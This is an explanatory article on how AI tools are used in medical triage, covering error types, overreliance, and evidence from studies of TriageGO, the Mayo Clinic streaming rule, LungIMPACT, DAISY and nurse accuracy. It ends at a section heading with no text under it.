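# Errors and overreliance in AI-assisted medical triage

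## What is medical triage, and what does AI do in it?

Medical triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care, before anyone has made a full diagnosis. Hospitals use it when patients arrive faster than staff can see them, especially in emergency departments. Artificial intelligence (AI) software now gives triage advice in hospitals and on patients' phones. Some of this advice is wrong, and how much harm it does depends largely on whether the nurse, doctor or patient follows it.

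*Emergency Department Triage* (2025), a joint position statement by the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) and the Emergency Nurses Association (ENA), describes triage as a rapid evaluation that determines the order in which staff see patients, or where they see them. Triage allows someone with a failing heart to be treated before someone with a sprained ankle who arrived earlier. Nurses do most triage, though other licensed staff may do it after training.

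The nurse decides within minutes, knowing only the patient's complaint, age, appearance, pulse and other vital signs, and whatever the medical record shows at a glance. Blood results and scans come later. ACEP and ENA want the first questions limited to those that affect priority, because general screening questions delay care.

### How a five-level scale works

Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5 (least urgent). The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) presents the index as four questions that the nurse answers in order. For example, a 58-year-old man might walk in and report that he has had chest pain for an hour.

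The nurse first asks whether he needs immediate lifesaving intervention. He would be level 1 if his systolic blood pressure were 80 and he had signs that too little blood was reaching his organs. But he is talking normally and his systolic pressure is 140, so the nurse moves on to the next question.

The nurse next considers whether the patient is at high risk. If active chest pain makes the nurse suspect an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a threatened one), the patient is assigned level 2. An electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, can help if staff record it within ten minutes, and an abnormal tracing also means level 2.

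The nurse may not suspect his heart, because the pain began after he moved furniture and it hurts when he presses on a rib. The third question is then how many kinds of resource he will need before a doctor can admit him or send him home. No resources means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3. He will probably need a blood test and a chest X-ray, which count as two resources and put him at level 3. Two blood tests would count as only one resource, because they are the same kind.

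Last, the nurse checks the patient's vital signs. If an adult has a heart rate above 100, takes more than 20 breaths a minute, or has an oxygen saturation below 92%, the nurse reconsiders level 2 but doesn't have to assign it. In one of the handbook's cases, a 34-year-old woman with abdominal pain and a heart rate of 102 stays at level 3 because her other vital signs are normal.

So the same man is level 2 or level 3 depending on one suspicion, formed in a minute or two. That level can greatly affect how long he waits. According to ACEP Now (2023), a magazine for emergency physicians, staff see high-acuity patients within minutes and often send low-acuity patients to a separate stream for quick treatment, while level 3 patients face long waits. More than half of American emergency patients are at level 3.

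Critics of the ESI emphasize this crowding at level 3. Two of them, who helped develop a rival tool, argue in ACEP Now that a healthy 20-year-old and a 70-year-old with diabetes, high blood pressure and high blood lipids would both get level 3 for chest pain if their vital signs were similar. That is true only if the nurse doesn't suspect a heart attack in either patient, because under the handbook a suspected heart attack warrants level 2.

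Other countries use scales such as the Australasian Triage Scale, the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale and the Manchester Triage System. Unlike the ESI, these set a time for each level within which a doctor should see the patient. ENA also insists that the level reflect the patient's risk, not conditions in the department, and warns that colleagues sometimes press triage nurses to downgrade patients when beds are short.

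### Under-triage, over-triage and how to count them

Under-triage means giving a patient a less urgent category than the case requires. This harms that patient first, because others go ahead of them in the queue. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* gives the examples of a major heart attack, a bleed around the brain and a tear in the aorta, all of which need prompt diagnosis and treatment.

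Over-triage is the opposite error, assigning a more urgent category than the case requires, and it mostly harms other people. A patient who could have gone to the fast stream takes a place in the main one, and sicker patients wait longer for a room. Brooks (2024), in *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*, also reports a concern that a high initial level sways later clinicians to order unnecessary tests or admit the patient unnecessarily.

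A single accuracy figure does not distinguish between these errors. Suppose 100 patients arrive and 10 are urgent. A triage rule's sensitivity is the share of those 10 it sends ahead, and its accuracy is the share of all 100 it places correctly. The table compares three invented rules.

| Rule | Urgent, sent ahead | Urgent, left waiting (under-triage) | Not urgent, sent ahead (over-triage) | Not urgent, left waiting | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
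|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone waits | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0% | 90% |
| Strict rule | 4 | 6 | 2 | 88 | 40% | 92% |
| Cautious rule | 9 | 1 | 15 | 75 | 90% | 84% |

The strict rule has the best accuracy, but it misses six of the ten urgent patients. The cautious rule makes 16 mistakes instead of 8, but only one of them leaves an urgent patient waiting. It over-triages 13 more patients than the strict rule and under-triages 5 fewer, so it is the better choice if under-triaging one patient is worse than over-triaging 2.6. Most clinicians would probably accept that trade-off. The choice is less obvious in a full department, where each over-triaged patient may delay care for someone who is really ill.

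All of this assumes that somebody knows which 10 patients were urgent. The reference standard is the judgement or outcome used to decide whether a triage decision was right, and the same decision can be right by one standard and wrong by another. For example, a patient with a severe allergic reaction needs adrenaline at once and is level 1 under the ESI, yet may go home the same day. A nurse who assigned level 1 was right if the standard is how urgently the patient needed treatment on arrival, but over-triaged if the standard is whether the hospital admitted the patient.

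### Four uses of AI

The use of AI closest to traditional triage is decision support, in which software recommends an acuity level and the nurse accepts or changes it. One such tool, TriageGO, was developed at Johns Hopkins University, where it replaced the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). Another, KATE, helps nurses apply the ESI. It is made by Mednition, a company that works with the Emergency Nurses Association.

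In radiology the queue consists of scans. Worklist prioritisation software checks each new scan for dangerous findings, such as bleeding in the brain, and moves suspicious scans up the list. A radiologist still reads every scan, including any with a bleed that the software missed, but that scan waits longer each time another moves ahead of it. Reviewers often treat this as a separate field. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), for example, excluded such studies from *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* because they do not concern the triage decision itself.

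Patients also get advice directly, with no nurse to check it before they act on it. A symptom checker is a website or app that takes in a person's symptoms and suggests whether and where to seek care. When patients make that decision for themselves, it is called self-triage. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) gives the British health service's NHS 111 online, launched in 2017, as an example of a symptom checker. Some checkers follow fixed rules and others use neural networks. People increasingly put the same questions to large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer in ordinary language, such as the one behind ChatGPT. The advice can be useful without a diagnosis, because someone with severe chest pain and breathlessness should be told to go to the emergency department whatever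 the cause.

Finally, robots and kiosks take over part of the nurse's information-gathering. The patient answers questions on a screen or aloud, and instruments take measurements such as temperature, pulse and blood pressure. The machine may only pass the results to staff, or it may also suggest a diagnosis or level of urgency, as with DAISY, a robot system that researchers in England have piloted. Errors can enter earlier than in the other uses, since a misheard answer or a badly placed sensor means that every later step relies on bad data.

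### How TriageGO produces a recommendation

TriageGO was originally called e-triage. Hinson (2023), one of its developers, says it was introduced at Johns Hopkins in 2017. The diagnostics company Beckman Coulter later bought the firm behind it, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* (2022). Most public descriptions of how it works come from its developers or its manufacturer, and the developers disclose in ACEP Now that they and the university are entitled to royalties.

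The nurse questions the patient and takes vital signs as before, then types the answers and readings into the electronic record. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) lists the data the software takes from that record as age, sex, means of arrival, chief complaint, active medical problems and five vital signs (heart rate, respiratory rate, oxygen saturation, temperature and systolic blood pressure). For the man with chest pain, these data cover much of what the nurse knows, but they leave out the ECG. They also leave out his colour, whether he is sweating and how the pain began, unless some of that is recorded in the chief complaint. If he is new to the hospital, his list of medical problems may also be empty.

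A statistical model uses these inputs to estimate the probability of three outcomes: critical care (death in hospital or transfer to intensive care), emergency surgery within 12 hours of the emergency department's decision about where the patient goes next, and admission to hospital. Hamilton, Strauss and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning and artificial intelligence*, describe the early version as a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of questions about the inputs, and the software combines the trees' answers into one probability. That version counted surgery within 12 hours of arrival, so it excluded surgery performed after a patient had spent more than half a day in the department.

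The developers fit a separate model for each hospital because the same fact about a patient can mean different things at different hospitals. According to Levin in *Electronic Tool, Clinical Judgment Replace Electronic Severity Index Triage System* (2017), patients who come by ambulance to a suburban hospital in the Johns Hopkins system are usually quite ill by local standards, while some people at the main hospital in Baltimore use the ambulance mainly as transport.

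Cutoffs then turn the three probabilities into one level. If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough, the recommendation is level 1 or 2. Otherwise the probability of admission decides between levels 3, 4 and 5. Hamilton and colleagues report that the early version recommended level 1 when the risk of critical care or an emergency procedure was above 15%. Suppose the model puts our patient's risk of critical care at 3%, of emergency surgery at 6% and of admission at 50%. By that cutoff he is not level 1. Outsiders can't tell whether 6% is enough for level 2, because Beckman Coulter removed the cutoffs from its white paper, *TriageGO System Helps Johns Hopkins ED by Assigning 56% More Patients*, as proprietary.

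The cutoffs matter as much as the model. Lowering the cutoff for level 2 reduces under-triage but increases over-triage, as in the table of 100 patients. The cutoffs also share the reference standard's problem. The patient with the allergic reaction who gets adrenaline and goes home has none of the three outcomes, so even a model that predicted them perfectly would give that patient a low-urgency level, and the nurse would have to overrule the software.

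The recommended level appears in the record within seconds, with a short explanation. The software uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the prediction among the inputs that produced it, then describes the largest contributions in plain language. Our nurse might read that the patient's age and complaint raised his risk and that his normal vital signs lowered it. The explanation can cover only what went into the model, so it can't include the fact that he looks grey.

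The nurse assigns the level, and Levin and colleagues write that nurses may choose one that differs from the software's recommendation. But Hinson told Brooks that most hospitals with the tool let nurses move only one level up or down. At those hospitals, if the software recommends level 4 for a patient whom the nurse would put at level 2, the closest level the nurse can assign is 3. Nurses who disagree can record why, and the developers use those reasons to improve the tool.

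### Following advice and overriding it

An override is a clinician's recorded decision that differs from the machine's recommendation. Whether it helps the patient depends on whether the recommendation was right. There are four cases, because the clinician can accept or override a recommendation that is either right or wrong.

| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse follows it | Correct level, no override | Accepted error, no override |
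| Nurse departs from it | Override that brings in an error (under-reliance) | Override that may correct the error |

Suppose the man with chest pain belongs at level 2. If the software recommends level 2 and the nurse enters level 3, the nurse has rejected correct advice, which is called under-reliance. If the software recommends level 3 and the nurse agrees, the nurse has followed a wrong recommendation. This is called an accepted error, and it leaves no override in the record. Overriding wrong advice does not always correct the error, because there are five levels to choose from. The nurse could reject a recommendation of level 4 and enter level 3, which is also wrong.

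Overreliance is narrower than accepted error, because it means following wrong advice when one's own judgement would have been better. A nurse who accepts the software's level 3 for this man has relied on it too much if they would have chosen level 2 on their own. If they would have chosen level 3 anyway, they have accepted an error, but the advice did not make their decision worse. The hospital's records look identical in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers must either ask for a decision before showing the advice or compare people who see the advice with people who do not.

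Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without adequate checking, is one cause of overreliance. For example, a busy nurse may see that the software suggests triage level 3 and simply enter it. A nurse may also examine the patient carefully but still defer to the software's plausible explanation. Because the software is often right, a correct triage level doesn't show that the nurse checked it.

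The four cases also apply to self-triage, with the patient in the nurse's place. But if a man gets advice from an app to see his own doctor next week and goes to hospital anyway, he usually just closes the app, so no override is recorded.

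## Does AI triage shorten waiting times?

Triage software can shorten one patient's wait by moving her up the queue, but the patients she passes then wait longer. Suppose eight patients are waiting for one doctor, who spends 15 minutes with each. The eighth patient will wait 105 minutes. If the software flags her as seriously ill and the nurse moves her to the front, she sees the doctor at once, and each of the other seven waits another 15 minutes. Their extra waits add up to the 105 minutes she saves, so the average wait stays the same.

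Moving a patient forward may still be well worth making others wait longer, since she could be having a heart attack. But a hospital won't see this benefit if it tracks only its average wait, and tracking only the patients it moved forward leaves out the longer waits for everyone else.

When some patients take longer to treat than others, the order in which they are seen changes the average wait. Suppose a patient who needs an hour is ahead of three who need ten minutes each. The four wait 0, 60, 70 and 80 minutes, an average of 52.5. If the doctor sees the three quick patients first, the waits are 0, 10, 20 and 30 minutes, an average of 15, even though the doctor works no faster. This is a large part of the case for a fast track, a separate stream for minor cases. But seeing quick patients first conflicts with the purpose of triage, because they are usually the least urgent, and the patient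 who needs an hour may be the one who can't safely wait 30 minutes.

A department can also cut the average wait by making better use of whatever it is short of, which is often beds. Someone with a sprained wrist may wait three hours for a bed he doesn't need. If a doctor treats him in a chair, he leaves sooner and the bed goes to someone who has to lie down. So the effect of AI triage on waiting times depends heavily on where the department sends patients once they have their triage levels.

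### TriageGO in three American emergency departments

The main evidence from live use concerns TriageGO, a decision-support tool from Johns Hopkins. Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *NEJM AI*, compared 174,648 visits to three emergency departments before and after they adopted the software. Levin and colleagues, who reused the data for an economic study, report that the comparison covered the 180 days before and after each department's start date. These dates varied between May 2021 and April 2023, according to the same study.

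After the change, patients reached a care area in 8 minutes instead of 12. The median length of stay, from arrival to departure, fell from 311 minutes to 292. Adjusting for other differences between the two periods reduced the 19-minute gain to 15.6 minutes, or 5%. Only about 4 of the 19 minutes seem to have come from the shorter wait for a care area and the rest from the time after that, though differences between medians don't add up exactly.

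The change in acuity levels suggests how AI triage might affect waiting times. The counts below come from Levin and colleagues, except the combined count for levels 1 and 2, which is the total minus the other levels.

| Acuity level | Visits before | Visits after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4 and 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
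| All | 83,404 | 91,244 |

Levin and colleagues attribute the shorter stays to assigning level 4 or 5 to many patients who would previously have been at level 3, where waits are longest. These patients could then go to a fast track. This explanation fits the small reduction in the initial wait, since a fast track speeds up the whole visit.

Taylor and colleagues found that minor cases received faster care and that triage also caught more of the serious ones. After the software was introduced, triage identified 83.1% of the patients who went on to need critical care, up from 78.8% before. A department can raise that figure by classifying more patients as urgent, but the share of patients at levels 1 and 2 fell, which makes the improvement more convincing. There was no such gain for patients who needed emergency surgery, though surgery is one of the three outcomes the model predicts.

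The before-and-after design is weak because anything else that changed at the same time could have shortened stays. If the first and last departments started on May 19, 2021 and April 4, 2023, the "before" period for both was a colder half-year and the "after" period a warmer one. For the first department, the "before" period was also the pandemic winter of 2020–21. Winter brings more respiratory infections and fuller wards, and when wards are full, patients who need admission stay in the emergency department for hours.

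The distribution of stays gives some reason to suspect a change of this kind. The upper limit for the shortest quarter of stays fell by 9 minutes, from 182 to 173, while the lower limit for the longest quarter fell by 58 minutes, from 554 to 496. A fast track should mostly help people with minor problems, few of whom stay for nine hours. Freeing beds could also have helped sicker patients, and an influx of short visits would lower every point in the distribution. The pattern therefore doesn't rule out a real effect of the software, but emptier wards would also produce it.

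The three departments recorded 7,840 more visits in the second period, so an influx of short visits is plausible. If all the extra visits were minor cases, about 4,500 other patients moved down to levels 4 and 5. If the extra visits had the same mix as the old ones, closer to 10,500 patients moved down. Either way, the software probably changed many triage levels, but an influx of minor cases would also lower the median stay without anybody leaving sooner.

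Levin and colleagues attribute the extra visits to the software, arguing that shorter stays made room for them. This can explain only part of the increase. If stays are 5% shorter, a department can see about 5% more patients without becoming more crowded, but visits rose by 9.6% with no added staff or space. The other half of the increase must have used spare capacity or made the departments fuller.

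Still, it is plausible that a busy hospital fills the time it saves with new patients, and this affects who benefits. Levin and colleagues estimate that the extra visits added $12.6 million to the hospitals' operating margin if most of an emergency department's costs are fixed, but only $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. A full department could pay up to $66.02 per visit for software that makes it 5% more efficient under the first assumption, but only $4.69 under the second. If demand is steady and no new patients fill the freed time, the limit under the first assumption is $8.00.

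The study has financial conflicts of interest. The software's maker provided funding, and Levin, who helped develop TriageGO, now works for Danaher, the parent company of Beckman Coulter, which sells it. This doesn't mean the numbers are wrong, and a sponsor can't easily change the recorded time a patient left. The conflicts matter more for choices in the analysis, such as which confounders to adjust for and whether to credit the software with the whole rise in visits.

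Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses by how often they agreed with the software. Nurses with higher agreement outperformed the software, while those with lower agreement did worse. A nurse who accepted every recommendation would do exactly as well as the software, so the nurses who outperformed it must have overridden it sometimes and usually been right to do so.

Agreeing with the software could be a sign of skill rather than a cause of good decisions, so it doesn't follow that the other nurses should agree more. Suppose the only choice is between urgent and not urgent, the software is right in 80% of cases, and two nurses never look at its advice. If their errors are unrelated to the software's, a nurse who is right in 90% of cases will agree with it 74% of the time, and one who is right in 60% of cases will agree with it 56% of the time. The better nurse agrees more often, even though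 the software has influenced neither of them. To find out whether following the advice helps, researchers would have to vary the advice at random, which Taylor and colleagues did not do.

### A paper rule at the Mayo Clinic

If the gain came mainly from sending minor cases elsewhere, a department might get it without any software at the triage desk. A field trial at Mayo Clinic Arizona, a hospital in Phoenix, comes close to testing this. The hospital has a "vertical" pathway, in which doctors treat patients in chairs and keep the beds for people who need to lie down. *Vertical Patient Streaming in Emergency Departments*, by Arshya Feizi of Harvard and colleagues in *Management Science*, describes the rule the team designed for this pathway. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Emergency Department Vertical Patient Flow Optimization*, by Hodgson, Saghafian and colleagues, reports the clinical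 results.

In the Mayo pathway, a doctor picks certain patients from the waiting room and sees each for perhaps 15 or 20 minutes. The patients then go back to the waiting room until their test results arrive. If a patient turns out to need a bed, the same doctor stays in charge, so nobody has to start again. The pathway differs from a fast track, in which patients at levels 4 and 5 join a separate queue, often with its own staff, and from stationing a doctor at triage to see everyone on arrival. Before the trial, doctors chose patients for the pathway at their own discretion.

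The researchers trained a machine learning model on 49,350 past visits to predict, from triage data alone, whether a patient would need a bed. Given one patient who needed a bed and one who didn't, the model ranked the first as more likely to need one about 85% of the time. The researchers fed its predictions into a mathematical model of the queues, which weighed the mistake of sending someone to a chair who then needs a bed against the mistake of making someone wait for a bed they don't need. They then simplified the result into a decision tree that staff could follow without a computer. Patients at triage levels 4 and 5 get priority for a chair, as do those at level 3 with skin, urinary or eye complaints. When the department is full, anyone in the waiting room becomes eligible for a chair.

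The AI was used before the trial began. Staff followed the old practice from February 1 to March 5, 2024, spent three weeks learning the rule, and used it from March 27 to April 30. The average stay fell from 258.7 minutes to 248.0, and adjusted estimates of the reduction ranged from 7.5 to 11.9 minutes. The share of patients who returned within 72 hours was 3.9% before and 3.8% after. INFORMS's *Simple Triage Protocol Cuts ER Wait Times Without Adding Beds or Staff* (2026), a press release from the society that publishes the journal, adds that the time from arrival to a decision about where the patient would go next fell by eight minutes.

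Staff applied the rule unevenly. The share of level 4 patients whom doctors saw in a chair rose from 18% to 60%. But for level 3 patients with skin, urinary or eye complaints, the group identified by the model, it rose only from 1% to 9% (21 people). Most of the change therefore came from treating minor cases in chairs. Hodgson and colleagues call that part of the rule intuitive, and a manager could have thought of it without machine learning.

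The size of the effect is barely believable. About 480 more patients, out of 5,493, went through the pathway than under the old practice. For the average stay for all patients to fall by 10.75 minutes, each of those 480 would have to account for about two hours saved, counting both their own time and that of whoever got the freed bed. That could happen in a department where people wait hours for a bed.

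Other changes could also explain this result. The department had recently opened, and staff in a new building may get quicker each month whatever rule they follow. The season also changed between February and April. Hodgson and colleagues add that people may work faster when they know researchers are measuring them. The result has the same weakness as TriageGO's and is about the same size (4% against 5%). Their agreement makes it more likely that routing shortens stays, but gives no reason to think that live software does this better than a rule on paper.

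### The Turkish study of 18,000 patients

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) appears to avoid the problem of seasons by assigning patients to different triage systems during the same weeks. It also reports much larger differences in waiting times. During 23 days in October and November 2024, a public hospital in Istanbul divided 18,000 adults equally among three methods. Nurses used the ESI for one group, the Manchester Triage System for another, and AI software from the Polish company Infermedica for the third. Average waits for a doctor were 25 minutes with the ESI, 35 with Manchester and 15 with the AI.

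Boğa also reports that the odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with the AI than with Manchester (odds ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47). Infermedica now advertises this figure as the finding of an independent study, and Boğa declares no ties to the company.

The mortality result isn't plausible. The confidence interval narrows mainly as the number of deaths rises. The interval from 0.32 to 0.47 implies a standard error of about 0.098 on a logarithmic scale, which is 0.0096 when squared. When deaths are fairly rare, the squared standard error is approximately one divided by the deaths in one group plus one divided by the deaths in the other. With an odds ratio of 0.39, that works out to roughly 150 deaths in the AI group and 370 in the Manchester group.

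That would mean about one Manchester patient in 16 died before leaving the emergency department. Normally, well under 1% of emergency visits end that way. The study also excluded anyone with unstable vital signs or an immediate need for lifesaving treatment, the people most likely to die there. It is also unclear how shortening the wait by 20 minutes could have saved more than 200 lives among the remaining patients.

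The groups also seem to have differed from the start. Boğa used the same criteria to class all patients as good, moderate or poor risk, based on vital signs, symptoms and preliminary diagnosis. Random allocation of 18,000 people should have made the three groups nearly identical in risk, but 20.0% of the Manchester patients were at poor risk, against 9.9% of the AI patients. Either the Manchester group was much sicker, and more of its members would die under any triage system, or the triage method affected the risk label, which then can't be used to compare the groups. Boğa calls the allocation randomised in some places and the design observational in others.

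Other figures are hard to reconcile with the methods. Two doctors looked for triage errors in 300 charts per group, but the results table reports errors as if they had read all 6,000. The ESI's reported error rate of 2.17% would be 6.5 charts out of 300. Patient satisfaction averaged 9.0, 8.0 and 7.0 in the three groups, and in each group every answer fell within one point of the average. The reported standard deviations of 0.81 and 0.82 would result if patients had split evenly among three neighbouring scores, which rarely happens. The ethics committee approved the study in June 2025, seven months after the last patient.

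Even if the rest of the study were sound, the shorter waits would need careful interpretation. Boğa doesn't explain how the three groups shared the department's doctors. If all three groups were in one queue, patients in the AI group could have been seen sooner because the others were seen later, as in the example of the eight patients. The study has so many unexplained problems that it shouldn't count as evidence that AI triage shortens waits, let alone that it saves lives.

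### Faster X-ray reports without faster diagnosis

The most reliable trial of AI prioritization comes from radiology. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the LungIMPACT trial, which covered 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested at five English hospital trusts. The AI checked every X-ray for abnormalities, and on randomly chosen days it also moved suspicious ones up the reading list. Because AI findings were available on both kinds of day, the comparison isolates the effect of queue position. Choosing the days at random controls for seasons, staffing and new buildings.

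Prioritisation shortened the first step, cutting the median time from X-ray to report from 47 hours to 34. The fastest quarter of reports took up to 6.6 hours with prioritisation and up to 15.8 without it, a smaller drop in hours than at the median but a larger one in proportion. In a queue that new scans keep joining, the median can fall even if the average doesn't, because many scans jump ahead while a few wait much longer. The slowest quarter of reports began at 93 hours with prioritisation and 99 without, so if prioritisation delayed some reports, the delays were somewhere in that quarter.

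The benefit did not extend to the later steps in care. Patients with a suspicious X-ray next have computed tomography (CT), a more detailed scan, and the median time to CT was 53 days in both groups. Patients who had lung cancer were diagnosed after a median of 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cancer stages were similar in the two groups, and treatment did not start sooner with prioritisation.

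Part of the explanation is that 13 hours is a small fraction of the time to diagnosis, which was more than six weeks. Even if every patient had kept the full 13-hour saving, the total would have fallen by little more than 1%. The trial, which included 558 people with lung cancer, could not have detected so small a change, because its estimate for time to diagnosis is compatible with anything from a 17% reduction to a 16% increase. But the trial does make it unlikely that early reports led to early scans and saved weeks, as people had hoped.

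Prioritising X-rays with AI didn't speed up the later steps, because those steps have queues of their own. Nick Woznitza, principal investigator of the trial led by the London hospital trust UCLH, said that after the report, someone has to tell the patient, book a CT appointment, find a clinic slot and put the case before a meeting of specialists (UCLH, 2026). If the next free CT appointment is two weeks away, getting the report a night earlier makes little difference. Under national guidance, a CT scan should follow a suspicious X-ray within 72 hours. Only 241 patients had a CT scan that quickly with prioritisation and 236 without, out of more than 13,000 CT scans.

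An earlier trial led by Woznitza, radioX, changed the later steps as well. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) tested immediate reporting by a radiographer, without AI. Patients with a suspicious X-ray could have a CT scan the same day. According to the LungIMPACT paper, the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Patients were still in the building when the report was ready, so nobody had to trace them and bring them back. LungIMPACT allowed immediate reading but didn't require it, and the hospitals seldom had the staff or the free scanner to act on an immediate report.

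This makes LungIMPACT partly a test of the National Health Service (NHS) rather than of AI, but hospitals buy software to use in the health service they have. The result may not apply to every radiology queue. For a patient with a brain bleed, 13 hours could be decisive, because the bleed can kill within hours and a surgical team may be ready to operate.

The longest delays in LungIMPACT occurred when the AI marked an X-ray as abnormal but the radiologist reported it as normal, and had little to do with the queue. In these 53 cases, patients waited 106 days for their cancer diagnosis, compared with a median of 38 days when the AI and the radiologist both called the X-ray abnormal. Some of the 53 might have been diagnosed earlier if the radiologist had gone along with the AI, though the AI may have marked something other than the cancer. Going along with it every time would have led to many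 unnecessary follow-ups. The AI and the radiologists disagreed on 30% of all X-rays, and in about three-quarters of those cases expert reviewers found nothing that needed action.

### The DAISY robot at Scarborough Hospital

Robots might also shorten waits by taking patients' histories and vital signs while they wait. Nurses would then have less to do, and doctors could order tests earlier. This would increase capacity, unlike changing the order of the queue. The University of York developed a system called DAISY to do this, working with the NHS trust that runs Scarborough Hospital in northern England.

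A patient using DAISY sits in a private cubicle, enters symptoms on a touchscreen and follows the system's directions for taking their own vital signs. Townsend, Plant and colleagues (2023), in *Medical practitioner perspectives on AI in emergency triage*, explain that the software uses rules written by a medical expert to link the answers and measurements to possible diagnoses and a level of urgency. It produces a report with suggested tests, and a clinician approves, changes or rejects the report. The designers don't intend DAISY for patients who need immediate lifesaving treatment.

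The pilot of the DAISY robot at Scarborough Hospital could not have shown that the robot shortens waits, because its report could not have led to anyone seeing a doctor sooner. ISRCTN's *The safety and performance of an automated robotic system (DAISY)* (2024), the study's entry in a public trial registry, states that patients return to their original place in the triage queue after using the robot, with no advantage or disadvantage. The York and Scarborough Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust also said that clinicians would treat participants only on the basis of the clinicians' own diagnosis. Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *Scarborough Hospital welcomes 'Daisy' the robot to help improve patient care* (2025) nevertheless told the public that the robot was there to help people "get to the right care faster".

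The researchers wanted to learn whether patients would accept the robot, how long a session took and how well its reports matched the clinician's opinion. They planned to recruit 100 patients in five months and enrolled 156 between February 2025 and March 2026. The study had no comparison group, and patients could take part before or after a nurse had assessed them. The registry lists the study as completed on March 31, 2026, but the latest version of the entry, from April, contains no results. Even a good match with clinicians' opinions would not show that the system saves anyone time.

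The published evidence on DAISY consists mainly of Townsend and colleagues' interviews with nine NHS practitioners in the summer of 2022, more than two years before the pilot. The system was still under development, so the practitioners had to imagine it, and they may have been polite because the interviewers belonged to the project. Most liked the idea. One expected the robot to cut the time spent taking a history, so that the doctor would only have to fill in what was missing. Another thought it might halve the triage nurse's workload if the hospital had enough robots.

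They also worried about what a robot would miss. Several said they can often tell a patient is very ill from skin colour, body language or unusual quietness, even when all the measurements are normal. One said of the robot, "I would always double check everything it did", at least while it was new. That caution would protect patients, but it would also use up the time the robot is supposed to save. A session can last up to 30 minutes, so one cubicle might handle as few as two patients an hour. If a nurse then repeats the questions, the robot could save time only by getting tests ordered earlier.

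## How often is AI triage wrong, and in which direction?

In most tests, AI triage systems, like nurses, over-triage more often than they under-triage. The share of emergencies they miss is less certain. Published rates for language models range from zero to more than half, and much of that variation comes from which cases the researchers chose and how they asked for the answer.

### How often nurses are wrong

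Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, checked the triage levels nurses assigned in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in northern California. Because there were too many charts to read, they wrote a computer rule to compare each level with what happened to the patient afterwards. The rule counted level 3 patients as under-triaged if they later needed a critical intervention, such as a ventilator or certain emergency drugs, and level 2 or 3 patients as over-triaged if they used fewer than two kinds of resource.

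By this rule, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of patients and over-triaged 28.9%. The under-triage rate is low because most emergency patients aren't critically ill. Among those who were, the nurses' triage levels identified 66%. The share of emergencies a chatbot misses is therefore better compared with the 34% that nurses missed than with the 3.3%, though the comparison is still rough because the kinds of patient differ. The highest under-triage rate at any hospital was three times the lowest.

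The rule uses information that was not available at triage. Suppose a nurse puts a man with a sudden, severe headache at level 2 because his brain may be bleeding. The scan is normal, and he goes home. Because the scan was the only kind of resource he used, the rule counts him as over-triaged, although the nurse was right to worry. If only patients at level 2 or 3 who used no resources are counted as over-triaged, the rate falls to 7.0% of visits. A similarly strict definition of under-triage gives 1.1%.

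Hindsight can also make a reasonable triage decision look like under-triage. Among emergency drugs, concentrated glucose, which treats dangerously low blood sugar, most often caused a level 3 patient to be counted as under-triaged. About half of these patients took insulin or another drug that lowers blood sugar, and some of them may have been fine when the nurse saw them.

*Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, from the same research group, applied the rule to 5,929 patients with a major heart attack, a bleed around the brain or a torn aorta. By that rule, nurses had under-triaged 2,175 of them (36.7%). But only 1,236 patients in the study were at level 3 or below, so at least 939 of the under-triaged patients were at level 2, which already means high risk. The rule counts a heart attack patient who reached the catheterisation laboratory within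 an hour as under-triaged if the nurse had not put them at level 1.

The harm from under-triage depended on the disease. Under-triaged patients with a torn aorta waited 9 minutes longer for someone to order a scan and spent 64 minutes longer in the department. For heart attacks, under-triage barely changed the time to an ECG, because these departments order one within minutes under a standing protocol.

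When two of the researchers read 50 of the charts, they agreed with more than 95% of the labels for correct triage and under-triage, but with fewer than half of those for over-triage. Some patients had moved through the department to definitive treatment so quickly that they received no critical intervention there. The over-triage labels deserve more doubt than the under-triage labels, at least for very sick patients.

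Triage error rates can be much higher in particular groups. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* (2026) covers 74,564 visits by children with mental or behavioural problems. Nurses over-triaged 57.1% of these visits and under-triaged 8.5%.

Nurses also disagree with each other. In *Reliability and validity of Chengdu pediatric emergency triage criteria*, two nurses at a Chinese hospital rated the same 20,540 records and reached a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their kappas with an expert were 0.63 and 0.73. Even an AI that made no mistakes would appear to make many if researchers scored it against either nurse.

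### Machines and clinicians on real patients

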